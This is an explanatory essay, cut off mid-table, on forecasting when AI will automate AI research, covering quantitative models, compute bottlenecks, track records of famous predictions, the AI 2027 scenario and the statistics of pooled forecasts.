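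None of these changes moves the date by close to 21 years. The threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons, because raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling. But the forecast now depends on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well, and on the assumption that the gain keeps doubling at the same rate. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI nears the point where it can do every coding task.

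For the revenue method, Lifland and colleagues relate the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the ECI, which had risen about 15 points for every tenfold increase in revenue. They extend that relationship to the revenue they expect a company to have when it first builds an Automated Coder, after allowing for slower growth. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gave a reason to avoid using revenue: nobody knows what level would indicate artificial general intelligence. The August version depends on a similar guess about the level that would indicate an Automated Coder.

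All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

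The three forecasters also gave different overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, even though they used the same model. The group revised these forecasts in November.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

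The early dates are within five months of each other, the medians span 26 months, and the late dates span 40 years. The differences come partly from the inputs each person chose and partly from changes they made to the model's output. Halstead's version gave a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which he found overconfident and cut to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors and for shortages of training data. He had done the same with an earlier model, whose median for a similar milestone was December 2028. His own forecast was 2030, which he now thinks was closer.

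### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his simpler model in about 15 hours in February 2026 to see whether the result depended on all that detail. It uses the same growth equation. AI can do a fraction f of research tasks so quickly that they no longer take up people's time, and the staff concentrate on the rest. This multiplies labour by

1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the tasks doubles labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The fraction f follows an S-curve as effective compute grows.

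Most of the inputs to Kwa's model are educated guesses. He assumed that AI had automated 25–50% of research tasks by January 2026 and that algorithms were then improving fivefold a year. He also assumed compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and more slowly after that. In the median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research around 2032. The model is conservative in some ways, since it excludes superexponential growth of the time horizon and keeps automation below 100%.

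The date depends most on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and on how much effective compute has to grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa put that growth between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. By a rough calculation, if AI had automated 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), automation would reach 99% around the start of 2029 at the low end of Kwa's range and in spring 2034 at the high end.

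The weight given to labour could change Cotra's answer tenfold but hardly affects Kwa's date. Cotra assumes compute stays on its old trend and works out how much labour a given speed-up would require, so a lower weight means much more labour is needed. In Kwa's model, compute and labour both grow quickly, so progress continues whichever counts for more.

Part of the gap between 2028 and 2032 comes from the models using different milestones. An Automated Coder only has to do software engineering, whereas Kwa's milestone is automating 99% of tasks across all of AI research. By Kwa's formula, the uplift of 20 that Kokotajlo requires corresponds to automating 95% of tasks. At the constant pace in the rough calculation, going from 95% to 99% would take one to three more years. The models also started from evidence gathered six months apart.

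Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. He may be right, but models that use the same equation could all be wrong in the same way. Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier years, as Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs, but judged this infeasible because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The AI Futures Model has the same problem, so neither model has an error margin based on past performance.

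### Can labour make up for a shortage of compute?

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a company can offset any shortage of compute with enough extra labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like left and right shoes, if it is below 1. The table shows how much faster research goes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming the two have equal weights.

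| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

The AI Futures Model's median is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.87, while Kwa's model uses 1. With ten times the labour, the two values give almost the same speed-up, so it would be hard to tell which is right using data from the early stages of automation. With unlimited labour, the speed-up levels off at about 100 if the elasticity is 0.87, but has no limit if it is 1.

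The best support for a compute bottleneck comes from AI researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said experiments were already queuing for computers, so abundant AI labour would not speed up research enormously. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Each experiment may also need more compute as the models it is meant to improve get larger, in which case even a growing supply of compute would not allow many more experiments.

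The best reply is that better researchers get more out of each experiment, because they can choose more promising ones, stop failures early and write more efficient code. Tom Davidson of Forethought, quoted in Tom's Hardware, thinks compute might not slow a software-driven explosion "until its late stages". Epoch AI replies that the acceleration will stall if compute and labour are complements.

METR's assessment is evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, but doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, compute can't be that strict a limit. Milder versions remain possible. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour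 and compute, but their findings were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Training compute could be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a company can't keep progressing through better algorithms alone. But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. Revenue from better AI could also pay for more computers, a slower feedback loop that both the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model leave out.

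### Do ideas get harder faster than AI improves?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought make the best-known case that AI can speed up its own development despite diminishing returns. They found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, which would put λ/β above 1. If AI then did all the research, doubling software efficiency would let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. This feedback would exceed the threshold for accelerating progress, and much more capable systems could follow within months. But their measure of research effort counts only people. Experimental compute was growing too, and any progress it caused makes the return to labour look higher than it was. Cunningham and colleagues include compute and get a return of about 1, which is at the threshold.

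Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent observers think that AI agents contribute to research but solve only the easiest problems, like a robot that reaches only the lowest apples. If so, early results could exaggerate what they will achieve later.

A burst of progress can also end because AI improves only part of the system. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The same work then takes 55% as much compute, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the gain could not exceed twofold until somebody improved the other. An observer could mistake such a burst for a lasting speedup.

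OpenAI's use of compute suggests that it does not expect the useful work to run out soon. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues count this growth among the best evidence for acceleration. The growth shows that OpenAI expects large benefits from this use of compute, but not that it has measured them.

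### Do gains in coding carry over to research?

Kwa's formula shows why research judgment could matter so much. If AI never helped with the tenth of research that needs the most judgment, the uplift could not exceed 10, however fast AI did everything else. If that part were a quarter of research, the limit would be 4.

Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. This is the best evidence for a bottleneck, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its model. But the gap has been closing quickly, which is the best evidence against a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary,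 unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those results cover only tasks with verifiable answers, and much of what researchers call taste concerns questions that have no quick answer.

Kwa made the most careful estimate of how much AI's coding gains speed up research, using the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and AI helped with nothing else, AI speeds up research by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result is nearly the same whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If other work had been a strict bottleneck, staff would have moved their time to it, and code output could not have risen eightfold. If AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

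The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.8, the eightfold rise in lines of code shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart for a small project. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

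In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Raising labour's weight from 0.55 to 0.7 increases that to only 1.6. Kwa's estimate describes the spring of 2026, and METR's covers the year to October. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by October, either coding gains had grown a lot over the summer or AI was already helping substantially with the rest of the research.

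## How have confident predictions by individuals turned out?

Kwa, Cotra and the AI Futures Project publish their assumptions, so readers can see which assumptions led to which date. Most people who name a year for a breakthrough give no model, so readers can judge them only by their record. The table lists seven well-known predictions, with the wording needed to judge whether each came true.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome |
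|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | False in 1980 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it) | "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | No such machine in 1978 |
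| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but "It might be 10 years" | 2021 or 2026 | AI rivals radiologists at reading images, and there are more radiologists |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | Not at everything people can do |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "in three to six months, where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | About right for his own company, wrong for software in general |
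| Gary Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast that AI would solve major problems in mathematics | "pure fantasy" | None | OpenAI published an AI solution to a famous one in September 2026 |

### Predictions that came too early

Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, a speech Simon gave in November 1957 (predictions reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2020). They expected a computer to become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and they expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The chess prediction took almost forty years to come true.

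Early AI researchers were also wrong about what a chess champion would mean. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) cites a history of the field, according to which they thought great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could do almost nothing besides play chess. Someone who shared the researchers' belief and predicted the date of that win perfectly would still have been wrong about general AI.

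Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965, as in RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. That makes the prediction about employment less extreme, but not the prediction about what machines could do, because workers can have a comparative advantage even over machines that can do every job.

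The Minsky quotation comes from Darrach (1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey. Minsky denied the words as soon as he saw them in print, and another researcher said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald", so the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. But nobody disputes that he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

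Other experts of the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. When Minsky made optimistic claims at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, only about a quarter expected human-level AI within 20 years. People still quote Simon and Minsky far more often than Pierce.

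Along with his prediction about radiologists, Hinton advised that people stop training them. Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected. The advice turned out badly. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000. A young radiologist writing in The New Republic knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

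The prediction itself did better. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, so Hinton's ten-year version is defensible if it refers to reading images, but radiologists do more than that. According to The Decoder, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient instead of replacing them. His prediction combined a roughly correct claim about AI's capability with a wrong one about its effect on the profession.

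Musk told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In a March 2024 post, he also pointed to 2025. When 2025 ended, he moved the date to the end of 2026. He has never specified a test for "smarter", so he and his critics could disagree indefinitely about whether his prediction came true.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He gave a number and a deadline but did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. His forecast was at most about a month late if he meant those companies, but wrong if he meant all the world's code, as many listeners assumed. He also said that in 12 months AI "may" be writing essentially all code, and the "may" makes that forecast hard to prove wrong.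 Neither forecast is much evidence about the pace of research, which rises far less than the amount of code.

### Predictions that came too late

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the mathematics forecast that Marcus dismissed as "fantasy". Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of claims about AI. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Schmidt as one of the few who expected this. The word "fantasy" suggests Marcus gave the forecast almost no chance, so his error was large.

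Todd expected AI to progress faster than most people did, and he had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He had assumed that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new insights. The table shows other forecasts he made in August 2025.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
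| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Both clear misses were forecasts of much slower progress than occurred, and only the revenue forecast might prove too high. Todd says he was cautious mainly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to limit the size of an error, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues.

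Todd reports that most other forecasters also underestimated progress over those 18 months, and that the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, but only slightly. Anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This suggests that company leaders don't only produce hype, but 18 months is too short to test their predictions about 2030. Progress was also unusually fast in that period, which favors the most optimistic forecasters, while the same comparison in the 1960s would have favored the sceptics.

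The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of those sceptics. In 1965 he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and in 1967 a program beat him. Armstrong sums up Dreyfus's position at the time as the claim that AI had almost reached its limit. Muehlhauser reviewed Dreyfus's report and found his criticisms of the methods of the day largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus could be right that those methods would not lead to general intelligence and still underestimate what they would do within two years.

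Early predictions are easier to prove wrong than late ones, because "by 1978" can be checked once that year ends, while "not for a long time" sets no deadline. Shannon wrote in 1963 that prophecies are more often than not "far too conservative", because people extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to look beyond famous examples by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when it was a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

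Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The first is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. The second is that people always predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is near enough to matter but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Of the predictions they labeled as expert, 21 of 62 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) from non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were no better than non-expert ones.

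Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. The expert-authority label was on 62 entries. Because it applied to predictions rather than people, five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), under the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

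Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. The share that fell 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else, though each group was small. Using a cleaned-up version of the data, AI Impacts (2015) found that among predictions made since 2000, the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than that from other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain much of that gap.

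Muehlhauser adds that the collection is narrow, since about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts he examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so the collection could show that some predictions were too early but not that any were too late.

The clustering remained after the correction, but it doesn't prove that the predictors were foolish. If human-level AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would be 20 years, even after decades without success. But those decades are also evidence about the rate. At 3.4% a year, the chance of getting from 1950 to 2010 without human-level AI is one in eight, so someone who had believed in that rate should have started to lower it.

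### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Because the scenario includes many numbers with dates, the group can compare it with actual events and estimate how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a development that occurs 20 months into the story would take about 27 months in reality.

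The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 it had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The table lists some of the individual results.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
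| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's head start in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Some of the rise from 65% comes from a change in method. In August the AI Futures Project dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had been furthest ahead of events. The February figure also depended on the averaging method, since counting each prediction separately instead of averaging by category gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. So the two gradings are not good evidence that AI progress sped up between them.

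The scenario has been less accurate about politics than about technology. It has China bringing its AI projects together in mid-2026 and working hard to acquire computing power, and the group says it would probably have heard if that had happened. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting how many people would see AI as an important issue, although it now wonders whether it chose a bad survey question. The group assessed its own forecasts, so its findings are not independent. Still, most forecasters never produce anything detailed enough to assess, and this scenario, which is 10–30% too fast after 16 months, has done better than most of the forecasts in Todd's comparison.

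The year in AI 2027's title was the most likely year for AGI (the mode), but many readers took it as a confident prediction. Before publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had already moved to 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Because these medians were later than the mode, the group itself thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario.

Some press coverage exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had moved his date back. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in The Guardian, The Independent and other outlets that compared the old mode with a new median or with output from the group's model, and reported the difference as a delay.

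### One person, many dates

The same post lists the dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI over the years. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project announced in April 2026.

| When they were asked | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
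| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, moved from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then January 2030. Both revised their forecasts again in November.

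Some of the movement in Kokotajlo's dates comes from differences between the questions. His two earliest medians are guesses based on the chance he gave to AI by 2040, and his November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Each year without AGI also rules out the earliest dates and automatically pushes the median back a little, but this effect can't explain a move of more than three years during 2025.

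Most of the other revisions followed from evidence. Lifland moved his median earlier in 2022 after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He moved it later in 2025 after correcting errors in the group's model and after METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. In April 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Forecasters who never moved their dates, or moved them in only one direction, would be harder to trust.

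Lifland's record up to April 2025 suggests that he changed his mind too slowly. He cut his median five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, they shouldn't be able to guess which way they will move next, so five moves in the same direction would happen by chance only about one time in 16. In 2021 he had been discounting short timelines because he thought they were common among people drawn to the field, a reasonable precaution that made him slower to shorten his own.

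These revisions can look like learning or instability, depending on how much of the forecast people remember. In the August 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was more than 40 years wide, so a two-year change in his median is small. Kokotajlo's interval ended in April 2030, so his January median of late 2029 was close to its late end. A reader who had noted only Kokotajlo's median would have needed to replace it twice in eight months.

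In 1959, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine smarter than any person for about 1994, give or take ten years. Although he gave margins of error and revised his date, he was still much too early.

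Cotra's forecasts for 2026 went out of date much faster. She published them in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was just under five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March she already thought this was clearly too conservative. Her forecasts a year earlier had overestimated progress on most benchmarks and underestimated revenue. She had forecast $17 billion of annualized revenue for three leading companies, and the figure used to score her forecast was $30.5 billion.

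She also chose five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in August with help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done one, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, but it was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

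Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her percentages implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by the end of the year. Three easier tasks and one harder one were done by mid-August, which is a little ahead of schedule, but ten tasks are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and these tend to suit AI.

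In January she had given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026. She saw no reason to raise it just because easier milestones had come early. People who heard only that an expert thought it could happen in 2026 would have missed that she thought there was a 90% chance it wouldn't.

### What a single public date is worth

Most of the people in the first table had something to gain from being heard. Leaders of AI companies need investors and staff, and an early date helps to attract both. People who warn about AI get more attention if they say the danger is close. Critics known for pointing out AI's failures have a reason to expect more of them. These incentives don't show that anyone is lying. Kokotajlo, for example, probably believed his date, because he planned his finances around it. He wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money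 within three years, because that was when he thought AGI would become more likely than not.

Public predictions can be a biased sample of opinion even if everybody is sincere. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates about a decade later. The comparison is rough, and half of the cases showed no clear difference, but the result is consistent with the idea that people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. Journalists then choose which announcements to report, and a date of 2027 makes a better headline than a wide interval around 2035.

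People also remember successful predictions more than failed ones. Schmidt was right about mathematics, but he also predicted in April 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen. Suppose that one forecaster in ten is skilled and names the correct year 30% of the time, while the others guess and are right 5% of the time. Someone who makes one prediction and gets it right then has a 40% chance of being skilled. If everyone makes five predictions and the public hears about anyone who gets at least one right, that chance falls to 29%. A well-known success is some evidence of skill, but in this example the forecaster is still more likely to be guessing.

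Vague terms let predictors claim success when it is unclear whether they were right. Someone who had predicted AI "smarter than any human by 2026" could point out that by autumn of that year AI could solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not. A critic could reply that in August it could not plan a wedding. A predicted date for a new exponential phase has the same problem unless it comes with a measure and a threshold.

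A serious argument for giving weight to insiders' predictions is that insiders know more. Company leaders see models months before the public does, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace rose when it included unreleased models. Todd's comparison also favors insiders. The AI Futures Project gives only a little weight to company researchers who expect automated research soon, because many other researchers expect it later. It argues that if nobody inside the companies thought an Automated Coder could arrive by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wouldn't, so the fact that some do must be at least some evidence that it will.

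According to Armstrong and Sotala's review of research on expertise, experts do well on repeated tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, and badly on unique events with no feedback. The head of an AI company is therefore probably more reliable on what the next model can do, where feedback comes every few months, than on when AI research will become fully automatic, where nobody has had feedback. Simon, Newell and Minsky were also insiders who knew the programs of their day as well as anyone, but they could not tell from this how many ideas were still missing.

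An insider's forecast for the next six months therefore deserves real weight, especially if the insider names a measure, and it is reasonable to read it as Todd's range of six to 18 months. The same person's date for general AI deserves much less weight. Insiders also disagree, so one insider's view reveals little about what the rest think, and the one who speaks in public is probably not typical.

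## Do surveys, panels and pooled forecasts do better than one person?

If we can't learn much about other insiders' views from one insider's date, we can ask many people and combine their answers into a pooled forecast. Pooling reliably reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares, and forecasters of AI progress have shared some large ones.

### The arithmetic of averaging

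Suppose three people forecast that a new phase will begin in 2027, 2030 and 2039 respectively, and it actually begins in 2029. Their average forecast is 2032.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the outcome (2029) | Squared distance from the average (2032) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 25 |
| 2030 | 1 | 4 |
| 2039 | 100 | 49 |
| Average of the three | 35 | 26 |

The average forecast is three years late, so its squared error is 9, which is exactly 35 − 26. The same subtraction works for any set of forecasts and any outcome. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

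squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their average. It can't be negative, so the pool's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members. Picking one of the three people at random would give a typical error of about 5.9 years (the square root of 35), compared with 3 years for the pool.

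The theorem does not guarantee that the pool will beat most of its members. In this example, the people who said 2030 and 2027 both came closer than the pool did. But nobody could have known in advance to pick the person who said 2030, and picking the wrong person could have meant an error of ten years.

One extreme forecast can make an average much less accurate. If a fourth person says 2060, the average moves to 2039, ten years late. The median moves less, from 2030 to between 2034 and 2035, which is one reason panels usually report medians.

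### Errors that people share

Averaging works because some people's errors cancel out other people's. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table uses individual errors of 6 years.

| Number of people | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
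|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 years | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two forecasts whose errors are independent. The first few added forecasts make the average more accurate, but adding more after that improves it by almost nothing.

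Nobody has measured how correlated forecasters' errors are when they predict a new phase, but there is good reason to expect a high correlation. Forecasters read the same papers and look at the same METR chart, and many can see each other's dates before giving their own. So a survey of thousands of people can measure precisely what the group believes and still be wrong by years.

### What forecasting tournaments found

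The best evidence on pooling comes from geopolitics. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. They trained some of their volunteers, put some into teams, and grouped the best performers together as "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

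In 2021 Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers used the tournament's data to study why some forecasts were better than others. Their model splits forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to err in one direction, such as overestimating the chance of every kind of upheaval. Information is how strongly forecasts respond to relevant factors, and noise is how strongly they respond to irrelevant ones, such as a vivid headline. Training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

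Averaging forecasts reduces noise too, because different people react to different irrelevant things, and it can combine pieces of information that different people hold. But it doesn't remove a bias they share or add information that none of them has. Missing information is a bigger problem for forecasting AI than for forecasting geopolitics, because a few companies hold much of the best evidence about the pace of research.

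Adding weak forecasters can make a pool worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. In Page's terms, the weaker bots probably added more error than diversity. Organizers can pick out good forecasters in such a contest because its questions close within months, but nobody has a comparable record of dating new phases of AI progress.

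### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, partly to learn whether good short-run forecasters hold distinctive views about the long run. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

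The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. Four of the 38 were about what AI would be able to do.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
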